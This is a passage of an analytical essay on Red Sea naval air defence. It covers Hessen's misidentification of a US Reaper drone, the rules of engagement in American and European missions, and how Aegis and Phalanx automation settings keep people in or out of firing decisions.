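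The fullest public analysis, *Analyzing the German Frigate Hessen's Near-Miss of a U.S. Drone* (2024), suggests that the crew received a negative answer rather than none. Jörg Stenzel, a German Army colonel, and Michael Posey, a US Navy commander, write that the crew bypassed the flagship of its own EU mission and went directly to Combined Task Force 153, the headquarters in Bahrain that led Prosperity Guardian. The reply led to the conclusion that the drone must be hostile. Both taught at the US Army War College, but they were working from press releases and news reports. According to a later DW report, the procedure German officials described allowed the crew to treat an object as hostile after either a negative answer or none, so the distinction made no difference to the outcome.

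#### Why nobody recognized the Reaper

The Reaper's transponder was off, and other warships in the area did not know its flight plan. Der Spiegel reported that it was on a separate counter-terrorism mission. The Houthis had already shot down two Reapers since the crisis began, so this one's operators may have wanted it to be hard to find.

Stenzel and Posey think the reply from Bahrain means either that the task force did not have a clear picture of what was flying or that it could not share what it knew because the drone's mission was classified. marineforum suspects the second, and hints that the drone was flying for "another agency". It adds that in some types of operation American ships do not share their Link picture with allies outside the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), such as Germany.

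Command in the area was also divided. Aspides had a Greek admiral ashore in Larissa and an Italian admiral at sea, Prosperity Guardian was run from Bahrain, and France, Italy and Spain directed ships from their own capitals. Italy's parliament did not formally approve the country's part in Aspides until 5 March. Stenzel and Posey think the new EU commander may not yet have had a full picture of the area, which would explain why Hessen's crew went to the Americans.

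Hessen's electronics dated from the late 1990s and could not identify the Reaper without its transponder. Stenzel and Posey think a newer system, which compares an aircraft's electromagnetic signature with a library of known types, could have done so. The navy had been trying to fix this shortcoming since 2006.

In both marineforum's account and Stenzel and Posey's, the Reaper was flying past the frigate rather than at it. That wasn't enough to clear it, since a drone passing a frigate may be heading for a merchant ship, and the Houthis also used drones to scout for missile attacks. But it does weaken the claim that the drone was "clearly" hostile. Although the drone was not attacking the frigate, the crew's procedure allowed them to treat it as hostile because they had failed to identify it.

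#### Why both missiles missed

Early reports blamed the missiles. The ministry then said the fault lay in how the frigate had guided them. According to the briefing to parliament, the cause was a technical error in one of the ship's radar systems, which the crew found and corrected immediately. Naval News inferred that the radar was APAR, which guides the SM-2 in flight and illuminates the target in the final phase.

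The target may have made the fault worse. The SM-2 was designed to counter fast bombers and missiles flying straight at the ship, while the Reaper was slow and crossing. An interceptor has to keep correcting its course to meet a crossing target, and the chance of a hit falls with distance. Stenzel and Posey think the fire-control settings were wrong for such a target. They add that the German Navy had carried out only a few carefully prepared test launches in 30 years because each missile cost from $500,000 to more than $1 million.

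The next evening the crew shot down two Houthi drones, one with the 76 mm gun and one with a short-range missile. marineforum believes the crew first fired a longer-range Evolved Sea Sparrow at one of these drones and missed again, and Stenzel and Posey see hints of this in the press releases. If so, the problem was not entirely fixed on the first night.

The Reaper therefore survived by luck. B2's editor, Nicolas Gros-Verheyde, counted both the misidentification and the miss as errors, and pointed out that the miss could have been tragic if the drone had been an attacker.

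#### What changed afterwards

More is public about how Germany corrected its fire control than about how it corrected identification. marineforum reported that the navy had adapted the fire-control algorithms for both longer-range missiles. Stempfle said the incident had been analyzed and the weakness corrected. The Maritime Executive took this to cover the sharing of flight plans, but Stempfle did not describe the new arrangement. US Central Command said the Reaper was undamaged and had continued its mission. It also said it was working with the EU to find out what had happened and to keep their aircraft and ships from endangering each other. Neither side appears to have published the findings. In August 2024, Hessen's captain, Volker Kübsch, said that questions about the American drone had tested his resilience (Schlüter, 2024, *Only the highest standards are good enough!*).

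At the time of the April missile attack, Hessen still had no connection to the American satellite system that warns of launches. The replacement of its long-range radar was not due to finish before 2027. Stenzel and Posey recommend that allies who cannot share a flight's details agree on a workaround beforehand. For example, a headquarters could tell a ship to hold fire on a particular track without explaining why.

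### Two checks that fail together

Hessen's crew probably had several minutes. They chose their longest-range missile, which suggests that the drone was still some distance away, and a Reaper flying at 200 mph covers only about 5 km a minute. Later in the deployment, the same crew had only about ten seconds in the worst cases, according to TWZ's *German frigate that fought off Houthi drones heads home after 58 days*. On 26 February they had time to ask somebody and to consult the command. Both checks should have made the decision safer, though how much depends on whether the second could catch what the first had missed.

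Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the unidentified drones near a ship are Houthi and half are American, that Houthi drones never answer IFF, and that American ones fail to answer 5% of the time. If a drone doesn't answer, the odds that it is Houthi are 20 to 1. The crew then asks a headquarters that fails to recognize 10% of American drones. If those failures are unrelated to the failures to answer IFF, a reply of "not ours" raises the odds to 200 to 1.

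But a drone with its transponder off is more likely than most to be on a mission the headquarters doesn't know about. If the headquarters fails to recognize 80% of such American drones, its answer raises the odds that the drone is hostile only to 25 to 1. The second check then adds very little, and the crew is nearly eight times as likely to be firing on an American drone as it thinks.

Hessen's captain had far more time to decide than a ballistic missile would have allowed, but did not know that the drone was a friendly Reaper. Its operators could have quickly confirmed this, but another ten minutes would have helped only if someone had used the time to contact them.

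## Who may order a ship to fire

Hessen's captain consulted the command before firing at the Reaper. An American captain who believes a drone is about to attack the ship doesn't have to consult anyone first, because standing orders authorize the shot. Such orders exist partly for moments when a captain can't reach anyone senior. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a US military legal manual, says one purpose of rules of engagement is to make commanders follow national policy even when they are out of contact with their superiors.

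### What an American captain may do without asking

The main American text is a 2005 instruction called the Standing Rules of Engagement. The Department of Defense (2023) released it in response to a freedom-of-information request, with large parts removed, but the core is public. A unit commander, such as a ship's captain, always has both the right and the obligation to defend the unit against either of these:

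- A hostile act: an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property that the government has designated. Force used to stop American forces from carrying out their mission also counts.
- Demonstrated hostile intent: the threat of imminent force against any of them.

A crew may shoot first when it faces hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. "Imminent" does not have to mean immediate, and people at any level may judge whether a threat is imminent, using the facts they have at the time. A captain who fires on a friendly aircraft by mistake has therefore not necessarily broken the rules.

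Force has to be necessary and proportionate. If there is time, the crew should warn the attackers and give them a chance to withdraw, which matters for boats and crewed aircraft but hardly for a missile. Before firing at something in the air, commanders should also consider how hard it is to identify, whether it is an uncrewed aircraft, whether it might be in distress or carrying a defector, and whether civilian aircraft are nearby.

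The department removed the list of aircraft behavior that suggests hostile intent and the conditions under which an area air-defense commander may direct an engagement. Those passages would probably be the most useful for judging a decision to fire on a Houthi drone.

If the government declares a force hostile, American crews may attack it without waiting for a hostile act or hostile intent. Nobody has said publicly whether Washington declared the Houthis hostile. Vice Admiral Wikoff was still describing even the strikes on Yemen as self-defense in August 2024, which suggests that it hadn't by then, but such a declaration could easily be secret. Even with one, a crew would still have to establish that a track was Houthi.

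Commanders can add supplemental measures for a particular mission, though some need the defense secretary's approval. Any that applied in the Red Sea are secret.

### Defending other people's ships

Unit self-defense covers the ship itself and other American forces nearby, but it does not automatically cover a Liberian-flagged tanker. Under the standing rules, the country where a merchant ship is registered has the main responsibility for protecting it on the high seas. But owners register much of the world's merchant fleet in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, none of which has a warship that could shoot down a missile.

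An American captain may defend foreign ships, under rules for collective self-defense, only if the president or the defense secretary authorizes it. International law permits proportionate force to protect foreign-flagged ships from unlawful violence, according to a US Naval War College overview quoted by VOA, the American government-funded broadcaster.

That permission evidently came, at least for escorts. Wikoff told the CSIS audience that the authorities for Operation Sentinel dated from 2019, when the United States began escorting certain ships through the Strait of Hormuz, and had covered Bab el-Mandeb since 2023. He did not say whether a captain could also defend a merchant ship that was within reach but not under escort.

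Two exceptions in the standing rules may have helped captains before anyone settled this. Captains suppressing piracy may defend the victims as they would their own ship, and captains assisting another vessel on the scene may defend that vessel in the same way. The crew of USS Carney was answering distress calls when it shot down three drones on 3 December 2023, so the second exception might have applied. But it appears in a passage about rescues in foreign waters, so a lawyer could argue that it was not meant for missile attacks on the high seas.

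### What the captain passes on

The published parts of the standing rules give authority to the unit commander and don't mention the tactical action officer. The captain typically sets that officer's limits in written orders, and none from the Red Sea are public. An invented set might look like this:

- Fire without calling me at any track that comes from Houthi territory at more than 250 meters per second and is heading for us or a ship we are escorting.
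- Call me before firing at anything slower, unless it is within 10 km of one of those ships.
- Do not fire without my order at anything that has answered IFF or is following an airway.

Under orders like these, the officer would fire at a cruise missile without asking the captain, but the captain would usually decide whether to fire at a drone. The third order also protects against firing on a returning jet by mistake under the first order, because a jet can be fast and come from the direction of Yemen.

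The same reasoning applies between the ship and its headquarters. Suppose that calling headquarters, describing the track and getting an answer takes 90 seconds. A crew that detects a drone at 20 km has about 200 seconds to decide, by the earlier calculation, so it can make the call and still have time to think. A cruise missile detected at 25 km hits the ship after 84 seconds, so if only headquarters could decide to fire, its answer would arrive too late.

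Authority given beforehand makes that call unnecessary because the government has already settled the questions that don't depend on the track: whether it is willing to fight the Houthis, whose ships it will protect and which weapons its captains may use. The crew then has to judge whether the track is a weapon, whether it threatens a ship they may defend, whether it will miss anyway, and whether their own missile could endanger someone else. Staff at headquarters usually can't answer these questions better than the crew can. The main exception is the question of which friendly aircraft are in the area, so crews with pre-approval to fire still needed to ask about a track like Hessen's Reaper.

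### The missiles that were probably going to Israel

Carney's shootdowns of Houthi missiles and drones on 19 October 2023 are hard to fit into these rules. At a briefing that day, Brigadier General Pat Ryder, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the weapons were flying north, "potentially towards targets in Israel". He also called the shootdowns a demonstration of the air defenses that the United States had built to protect its partners and interests (Department of Defense, *Pentagon Press Secretary Air Force Brig. Gen. Pat Ryder Holds an On-Camera Press Briefing*, 2023).

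Martinez (2023) reported in *US Navy destroyer in Red Sea shoots down cruise missiles* that the preliminary American assessment was that Carney had not been the target. An official said the crew had fired in response to a perceived threat. Ryder would not say who had given the order and stressed that American forces had an inherent right to self-defense, according to Overt Defense's *USS Carney Shoots Down Houthi Missiles, Drones In Red Sea* (2023).

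Over the next few days, the explanation focused more on the ship itself. Ryder said on 23 October that the missiles might have been going to Israel but were "within the range of the ship". Washington Examiner's *After 'uptick' in attacks on US forces in Iraq and Syria* (2023) presented this as a clarification that the missiles had been heading directly toward Carney, but Ryder had not said that. At another Department of Defense briefing the next day, he said that Carney had "made the decision to take those missiles down".

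"Within range" could mean that Carney could hit the missiles or that the missiles could hit Carney. Only the second is a reason for self-defense, and it would be true of almost any missile flying past.

At least two arguments could justify the shots under the standing rules. The first is unit self-defense, which applies if the crew reasonably believed the weapons threatened the ship. That is plausible for the first few weapons, since a crew can't know where a cruise missile heading up the Red Sea will end up. It is less convincing after several hours of weapons flying past in the same direction, although the Navy has not published their courses.

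The second is collective self-defense of Israel. This fits Ryder's first statement better, but the president or the defense secretary would have had to authorize it before or during the attack. They probably did so in advance. Washington was already moving ships and aircraft to the region to support Israel and deter its enemies, and if the captain already had that authority, Ryder could truthfully say that the captain made the decision. This is an inference, because no such order is public.

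Classifying a shot as unit self-defense can also affect whether the president must report it to Congress. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must notify Congress within 48 hours of introducing American forces into hostilities, and must withdraw them within 60 days (90 in some cases) unless Congress approves. Crisis Group's *Bending the Guardrails* (2024) quotes a 1980 Justice Department opinion that lawfully stationed forces who only defend themselves have probably not been "introduced" into hostilities. According to Just Security's *Regional Conflict in the Middle East*, the White House had sent Congress no such report about the Red Sea shootdowns by early January 2024. If a captain's shots count as unit self-defense, a long series of them can become a conflict without a vote in Congress.

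Crisis Group dates direct fighting between the US and the Houthis from this engagement and suggests that the Houthis may have shot down an American Reaper drone on 8 November in response. It also says they turned to merchant ships because they could not hit Israel directly. If so, Carney's shots may have helped bring on the campaign against shipping. But the Houthis might well have attacked merchant ships anyway, and if Carney had held fire, other defenses would have had to stop missiles that could have killed people in Israel.

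### What a European frigate may do

A frigate under Operation Aspides would have had a weaker case for firing on 19 October. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/583* (2024) established the mission as "defensive in nature". Crews may use necessary and proportionate force to defend their own ships and third-party vessels against an imminent or ongoing attack. The published mandate therefore seems to give a crew no basis for shooting down a missile flying over the Red Sea toward a city unless they think it threatens a ship.

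For merchant ships, though, the EU text is broader than the American standing rules. It covers third-party vessels from the start, while an American captain normally needs separate authorization to defend foreign ships. Aspides crews may accompany ships anywhere from the Red Sea to the Persian Gulf but protect them against attack only in a smaller area, whose boundaries are in unpublished planning documents.

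The mission's rules of engagement are unpublished too. They are part of the operation plan. The Political and Security Committee, made up of ambassadors from the member states, agreed on 14 February 2024 that the plan should be approved, as the Council of the European Union recorded when it launched the mission. The committee can also amend the rules without going back to the Council, but only the Council can change the mission's objectives or end it. The Council amended the mandate in 2026, and Baird Maritime's *European Council updates mandates of Aspides and Atalanta naval operations* still describes the operation as defensive.

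Governments can narrow these rules further for their own ships through limits called national caveats, but no country appears to have published its caveats for the Red Sea. Governments can also act outside the mission. In September 2026 Italy, one of the mission's main contributors, said it was preparing its own naval mission because it could not wait for the EU, according to MarineLink's *Italian Defense Minister Calls for Stronger Naval Protection in the Red Sea* (2026).

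#### French and British practice

France was shooting down drones under national authority before Aspides existed. In December 2023 the crew of the frigate Languedoc shot down two drones from Yemen. *Statements made by the Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs Spokesperson* (2023) calls this "an act of legitimate self-defense", which is easier to accept than in Carney's case because the drones were heading toward the frigate.

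Vice Admiral Emmanuel Slaars, who commanded French forces in the region, told reporters the next month that Languedoc escorted French-flagged ships and others with "French interests" independently of Prosperity Guardian, Ruitenberg reported in Defense News. Between escorts, the frigate could patrol zones assigned by the American-led operation, but it always remained under French command. The Americans could therefore influence where Languedoc patrolled, but probably not when its captain fired.

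Slaars also said that shooting down reconnaissance drones could prevent a deadlier attack. This stretches self-defense somewhat, since a drone that carries only a camera can't sink a ship. But Rear Admiral Miguez said missiles tended to follow such drones, so a captain could reasonably treat one as part of an imminent attack.

French crews have also fired to protect merchant ships. In a later case, a frigate's crew shot down a drone they believed was threatening a container ship belonging to the French company CMA CGM, according to The Maritime Executive's *French Frigate Downed Drone Threatening CMA CGM Ship in Red Sea*.

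Less is public about British rules. On 16 December 2023 the crew of HMS Diamond shot down a drone targeting merchant shipping, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. The United States announced Prosperity Guardian two days later, so Diamond's captain must already have had British authority to defend merchant ships, or have judged that the drone also threatened the destroyer. The British government has not published the rules that applied or said which decisions the captain had to refer to London.

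American captains sailing alongside these ships normally followed their own rules, so two warships guarding the same merchant ship could have different authority to fire at the same drone. Under the US standing rules, American forces placed under a multinational commander can follow that force's rules for the mission if the defense secretary agrees, but they always keep their own right of self-defense.

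| | Public | Secret or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Definitions of hostile act and intent; the captain's right of self-defense; who may authorize the defense of foreigners | Red Sea supplements; any declaration that the Houthis are hostile; captains' orders to their watch officers |
| Operation Aspides | Defensive mandate; protection of third-party vessels; necessity and proportionality | Detailed rules of engagement; boundaries of the protection area; national caveats |
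| France | National command; official explanations of some shots | Rules of engagement; what a captain must refer to Paris |
| Britain | Reports of particular shots | Rules of engagement; what a captain must refer to London |

### What officers told the French Naval Academy

Simoneau-Byrne and colleagues at the French Naval Academy seem to have done the only study comparing how officers experienced these differences. They interviewed officers from several navies, gave them questionnaires, and sorted the answers by theme. They also compared the official mandates of the European and American-led operations.

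British and American crews rated their own freedom to engage higher than other crews rated theirs, and attributed this to flatter command structures and authority delegated in advance. Southern European officers, particularly Italians and Spaniards, described more centralized decisions and said they relied heavily on direct confirmation from national authorities. French and Italian officers reported hesitation in combined operations with American forces because the two sides interpreted their rules of engagement differently. Officers also worried about the political consequences of an unintended engagement and the lack of a common escalation procedure across EU forces.

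These findings are plausible but hard to check, because the paper omits the sample size, a breakdown by country and the questions asked. It mentions statistical methods but reports no statistics, so "higher" could mean a large difference among many officers or a small one among a few.

The Spanish answers are especially hard to interpret because, according to the paper, Spain stayed out of Aspides. Its officers may have been describing Atalanta, the EU's anti-piracy mission, to which Spain was the main contributor. The delay from calling Madrid is much less dangerous when the threat is a suspicious skiff than when it is a missile.

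The paper is also inconsistent about the Americans. It describes their command structure as flatter in one place and credits them with "more centralized authorization" in another. Both could be true if Washington sets the rules and the ship decides when to fire, but the paper doesn't make that argument. It also attributes strikes on Houthi launch sites to Prosperity Guardian, although its introduction says those strikes belonged to a separate operation. Some of what it calls the broader rules of Prosperity Guardian may therefore be rules for bombing Yemen, which would reveal little about defending a ship.

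The confirmation mentioned in the Italian answers probably concerned slower or ambiguous cases, or changes to what the ship was allowed to do, because crews would not have had time to call Rome about every missile. The paper also reports hesitation, but it doesn't say how long anyone hesitated or whether a shot came too late as a result.

### Tight rules and broad ones

The case for tight rules is that crews make mistakes and that even correct shots can widen a war. In 1987 an American fighter pilot over the Persian Gulf fired two missiles at an unidentified target that the pilot considered a threat. Both missed, and the State Department later admitted that it was not clear an attack had been imminent, according to Just Security. A rule requiring the pilot to wait for better evidence might have prevented the shots. Some military lawyers have also wanted a firmer basis for the American rules.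 Colonel Corn, in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, called for recalibrating them around the public authority to use force.

Supporters of broad rules worry more that an attacker will get through. Under the American standing rules, commanders are to write mission rules and train on them so as to avoid "any hesitation" about whether and how to use force. Simoneau-Byrne and colleagues likewise conclude that crews under the more restrictive European mandate need clear chains of authority, because they have to wait for an attack before they can strike.

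Part of this disagreement can be put as a threshold. Let W be the harm from shooting down the wrong aircraft, M the harm from letting a real attacker through, and p the probability that the track is hostile. If waiting would bring no new information, firing does less expected harm when

p > W / (W + M)

If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire would do equal harm, the crew should fire at anything more likely than not to be hostile. If wrongly firing would be 49 times worse, as it might be when the track could be an airliner, the crew should be at least 98% sure. In the invented example about Hessen, the crew believed the odds were 200 to 1 (99.5%) that the track was hostile, when they were really 25 to 1 (about 96%). Since nobody was aboard the Reaper, 96% would arguably have been enough, but not if the track could have been a crewed jet and the crew was using the 98% threshold.

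How strict the rules for firing should be therefore depends on what the ship is tracking. Broad authority to shoot at ballistic missiles carries little risk, because they are so easy to recognize. Drones usually leave enough time for a stricter rule, but the rule helps only if the crew uses that time to ask someone who knows what is flying. Hessen's crew fired at an American drone while under a strictly defensive mandate, which limited the reasons they could fire but did not give them better information about the target.

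The formula also leaves out escalation, which can follow even from a correct shot. That risk depends mostly on whom a crew may defend and whether it may strike the launchers. Governments can decide both long before a crew detects anything. They could reasonably forbid strikes on Yemen, or shots at missiles bound for another country, while letting a captain fire immediately at anything attacking a convoy.

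There is little public evidence on whether either approach caused problems in practice. No published account describes a European crew missing a chance to shoot because it was waiting for permission. But a navy would have good reasons to keep such a case quiet, since it would be embarrassing and useful to the Houthis.

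## What runs automatically and what waits for a person

A captain can order the tactical action officer to fire at anything fast and low coming from Yemen, and can set the ship's computer to apply much the same rule. The officer looks at each track before acting, but the captain's choice of setting determines whether anyone has to look before the computer acts.

The rules that American ships used in the Red Sea are secret, but naval officers have publicly described how the settings work. The fullest description is in Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, which Captain Pete Galluch then commanded, and watched sailors fire simulated missiles.

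### Four settings and a key

Aegis does some of the work by itself in every setting. Its radar can search for objects and follow more than 100 of them at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A computer called Command and Decision merges data from several sensors into tracks. Once an operator has selected a weapon, another computer calculates when to fire and where the interceptor should meet the target, as Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, explains. The settings change how much of the remaining work a person has to do:

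| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does | How the crew stops a shot before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object and supplies the calculations | Selects the track, works through each step, orders the shot and presses the button | Does not press the button |
| Semi-Auto | Also prepares part of the firing solution (the aim and timing needed for a hit) | Completes it, decides and fires | Does not press the button |
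| Auto SM | Prepares more of the engagement | Takes one deliberate action to fire | Withholds that action |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the criteria | Sets the criteria beforehand, then watches | Turns the key or switches the rule off |

The captain can choose different settings for different threats. One doctrine statement can apply Auto SM to aircraft while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which leave the crew less time to react.

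The key operates the Fire Inhibit Switch. When it is out, or turned to red, no current can reach the launchers, whatever the software does. Turning it to green arms the launchers. In the Auto-Special demonstration, the tactical action officer kept a hand on the key and turned it back to red as soon as the missile had launched. Scharre at first felt cheated by this, then realized that the crew did not trust the automation and was not supposed to.

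After launch, the crew could also press a button that made the simulated missile destroy itself a few seconds later. This would be much more useful against a distant target than a close one, since an interceptor averaging 900 meters per second takes over a minute to travel 60 km but only about three seconds to travel 3 km.

Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the sea-based part of American missile defense, said at CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* in 2021 that "auto" takes an engagement up to the point of pressing the button, and in some cases can press it. But in Scharre's account, Auto SM never fires until a person acts. Druggan may have been simplifying for an audience, or the settings may differ between versions of the software. Because the two accounts disagree, knowing that a ship was in "auto" would not prove that a person had approved a particular shot.

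### One rule and five tracks

A doctrine statement is an if-then rule. According to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), the "if" part can refer to a track's range, bearing, altitude, course, speed, label and IFF reply, whether it is approaching, how close it will pass, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater.

Here is an invented statement for a destroyer west of Yemen. The computer fires two missiles at a track in the air if all of these are true:

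- It is faster than 250 meters per second.
- It is lower than 100 meters.
- Its bearing from the ship is between 030° and 120°, toward the Houthi-held coast.
- It is approaching and will pass within 2 km of the ship.
- It has not answered IFF.

The captain activates the statement in Auto-Special at 20:00, with the key at green, and goes to bed. At 02:10 a cruise missile comes over the horizon. The computer checks five numbers and launches an interceptor within seconds. The captain authorized that launch by activating the statement six hours earlier, before the ship had detected the missile.

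The same rule gives these results for five tracks, all approaching the ship:

| Track | Speed (m/s) | Height (m) | Bearing | IFF reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile from Yemen | 290 | 8 | 075° | none | Computer fires |
| Attack drone | 50 | 80 | 080° | none | Too slow, so a person decides |
| Airliner | 240 | 10,000 | 100° | civilian | No automatic shot |
| Cruise missile that has circled behind the ship | 290 | 8 | 200° | none | Wrong bearing, so a person decides |
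| Friendly jet flying low with a broken transponder | 260 | 60 | 090° | none | Computer fires |

The last two results come from mistakes in the rule. The captain could spare the jet by raising the minimum speed to 280 meters per second, but then the computer would also ignore a slightly slower missile. Widening the range of bearings would catch the missile behind the ship, but would also expose more friendly aircraft. Exempting anything that reports its position as a friend over Link 16 would be better, as long as the jet's Link 16 is working.

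Under Auto SM, the computer would select the same tracks by the same criteria, but it would prepare the shot and wait, giving someone a chance to recognize the jet.

This is rule-based automation. The computer compares measurements with limits that people have entered, and the same measurements always produce the same result. It does not learn from previous attacks or infer why a jet might be flying low. Montgomery counts Aegis as "narrow AI" under a definition that covers any machine that accomplishes complex goals. Druggan said that engineers had used machine learning to improve the algorithms that tell a warhead from other objects in space, but he described weapons doctrine as rules that people set ahead of time.

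Rules that only label tracks can matter as much as firing rules, because a firing rule may use the label "hostile" as one of its criteria. If it does, whoever approves the label may in effect be approving the shot. A wrong label from another ship could also lead to a shot.

### When a captain would hand over the shot

The officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis start drafting these rules months before a deployment, using intelligence about the weapons they expect to face. The captain approves the rules, and only the captain may activate them unless a written order gives that power to the tactical action officer. A Navy specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes doctrine as something people enter manually to adjust and select the system's automated reactions.

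Scharre timed the demonstrations. In manual mode, the crew took well under a minute to go from a new track to a launch. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds of the key turning green.

How much this matters depends on how late the radar detects the target. Suppose the three settings take 40, 18 and 5 seconds, and the radar needs another 5 seconds to form the track. With the inputs from the earlier cruise missile example, an interceptor must leave the ship at least 13 seconds before the missile would hit, or 28 seconds before to leave time for a second shot.

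| Missile detected at | Manual | Semi-Auto | Auto-Special |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km (84 seconds out) | two shots | two shots | two shots |
| 15 km (50 seconds out) | too late | one shot | two shots |

A crew that detects one missile at the horizon gains little from full automation. Galluch similarly told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two threats. But a watch of ten or twelve people might also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and shooting at small boats while cruise missiles approach from several directions. "There comes a time when you can get overwhelmed," he said. For that case, captains prepare a package of saturation doctrine that can be activated with one button.

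Otherwise, Galluch preferred to leave firing rules switched off. He was comfortable sailing around the Gulf for months with none active, as long as he had tested them and could switch them on in seconds.

The operators Montgomery interviewed didn't trust Aegis enough to let it fire under supervision, partly because they didn't fully understand how doctrine statements interacted and partly because radar sometimes detects things that aren't there. Druggan, who was responsible for developing the system, said crews were comfortable with automation and used it daily. His role may have influenced his view, but Montgomery's paper doesn't say how many operators it is based on. Druggan and the operators may also have been describing different uses of automation, since an officer can be comfortable letting the computer label tracks but not letting it fire.

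The radar problem did occur in the Red Sea. If the radar placed one of the 780-knot false returns (about 400 meters per second) low over the water on the right bearing, the invented rule would make the ship fire two missiles at it. To guard against this, crews run their rules on arrival with the key at red and see whether anything in the area sets them off. But Scharre notes that this only tests the rules against peacetime conditions. The test might not include a sandstorm during an attack with friendly jets overhead.

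Automation can also prevent a bad shot. Scharre thinks that well-written doctrine would not have fired at the airliner that the crew of USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, because the airliner was answering IFF and flying a commercial route. He is probably right, but the crew was convinced that the airliner was a fighter, and the captain could still have ordered the shot manually.

### Phalanx and the European systems

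The Phalanx gun, a close-in weapon system (CIWS), works separately from the ship's missiles. It has cameras and its own search and aiming radars, and fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. Its computer also follows preset criteria, chiefly whether an object is approaching, how fast it is flying and whether it could hit the ship. The gun does not use IFF.

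A person normally controls the Phalanx gun directly, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025). If more threats arrive than a person can track and engage, the operator can switch the gun to automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. The operator can stop it by ordering it to hold fire or by leaving automatic mode. Once a shell has left the gun, the operator can't destroy it by pressing a button, as is possible with an Aegis missile.

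Less is public about European ships. British, French and German warships also use a computer to combine the sensor data and calculate the shot, and a person can stop the shot by withholding approval. The British and French ships fire Aster missiles, which use their own radar to find the target in the last part of the flight. The German frigate Hessen fires SM-2s, which need the ship's radar to illuminate the target, so switching off that beam should normally make them miss. HMS Diamond also carries Phalanx. None of the three navies has published which automatic modes its crews used.

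People clearly made the decision when Hessen's crew fired at the American Reaper and when Diamond's crew held fire on a ballistic missile. *French Frigate Captain Describes Frenetic Red Sea Combat* (Newdick, 2024) quotes the captain of the French frigate Alsace as saying his crew had used all of its air-defense equipment, from Aster missiles to heavy machine guns. French forces also shot down a drone with a helicopter's machine gun, which a gunner aims by hand.

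### USS Gravely, 30 January 2024

At about 11:30 p.m. Yemen time on 30 January 2024, the Houthis fired one anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and USS Gravely shot it down. There were no injuries or damage. US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2024) announced the shootdown but did not say how close the missile had come or which weapon the ship used.

The next day, four American officials told CNN that the missile had come within a mile of the destroyer before its Phalanx gun shot it down (Bertrand, 2024, *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*). No Houthi attack had come so close to an American warship before, and no crew had used Phalanx against one. American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. A senior defense official then confirmed to Military Times that the gun had stopped the missile within a nautical mile of the ship.

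Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2 fly at about 1,100 km/h, or roughly 300 meters per second, according to *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024). At that speed, a missile one nautical mile away is about 6 seconds from impact. At eight nautical miles it is about 50 seconds away, or 43 if the officials meant land miles. The shells take around two seconds to travel a mile, so if they hit the missile one mile out, the gun must have started firing about eight seconds before the missile would have reached the ship.

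Officials would not explain why the missile had come so close. One declined to tell Military Times why the crew had used Phalanx when destroyers carry several longer-range weapons, but rejected the suggestion that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated. Another, citing operational security, refused to tell The War Zone how Gravely had shot the missile down. Central Command did not specify whether Gravely had been the target, as The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024) points out.

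Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told Military Times that the missile may have flown so low that the radar detected it late. He said the ship may have fired Evolved Sea Sparrows and missed, or may not have been carrying any, and that the crew may also have tried the 5-inch gun first. The War Zone thought the crew had probably used decoys or jamming as well.

These explanations would call for different remedies. If the ship detected the threat late, the crew may have done everything right in the time it had. If interceptors missed, the Navy would need to look at the missiles or their guidance. If somebody dismissed the track as clutter or spent too long identifying it, an active doctrine statement might have triggered a shot in time. No published evidence rules any of these out.

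American destroyers and aircraft had by then shot down at least 19 anti-ship missiles, according to The War Zone's count of official announcements, so about one in 20 had reached the last layer of defense. One case is too few to estimate how often that would happen, but it shows that a ship's outer layers could fail against a single missile, without a saturation attack.

### Which settings Red Sea crews used

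The direct statements mostly describe people deciding whether to fire. Vice Admiral Cooper and USS Mason's captain said captains had 9 to 15 seconds to decide how to respond to a ballistic missile. Captains would have nothing to decide if Aegis were firing automatically in its Auto-Special mode. Sailors on USS Laboon conferred with other ships before firing. These accounts are good evidence that people ordered at least some of the shots, but they don't include the Aegis setting the ships were using.

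We can't tell the setting from the reported times either. USS Carney's captain gave a time of 9 to 20 seconds, which is about what Scharre's demonstration would suggest for Semi-Auto. But a practiced crew might manage that in manual, and a crew using Auto SM might spend most of that time checking the track.

Three indirect arguments suggest that Auto-Special was rare:

- Galluch reserved it for attacks that would overwhelm the watch. Up to early February 2024, Central Command's announcements mostly described ships shooting down one or two objects at a time, according to Military Times.
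- Montgomery wrote that Navy doctrine deliberately puts a human step before firing.
- Carrier jets were often flying near the ships. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, says the ability to return quickly to human control is especially important when friendly aircraft are around.

All three sources describe general practice from before the campaign, and Montgomery was mainly concerned with peacetime. A captain who expected several missiles that night could well have departed from that practice. The attack of 9 January 2024, with 21 drones and missiles, fit Galluch's case for automation better than most attacks did, although several ships and a carrier's jets shared the work of stopping them.

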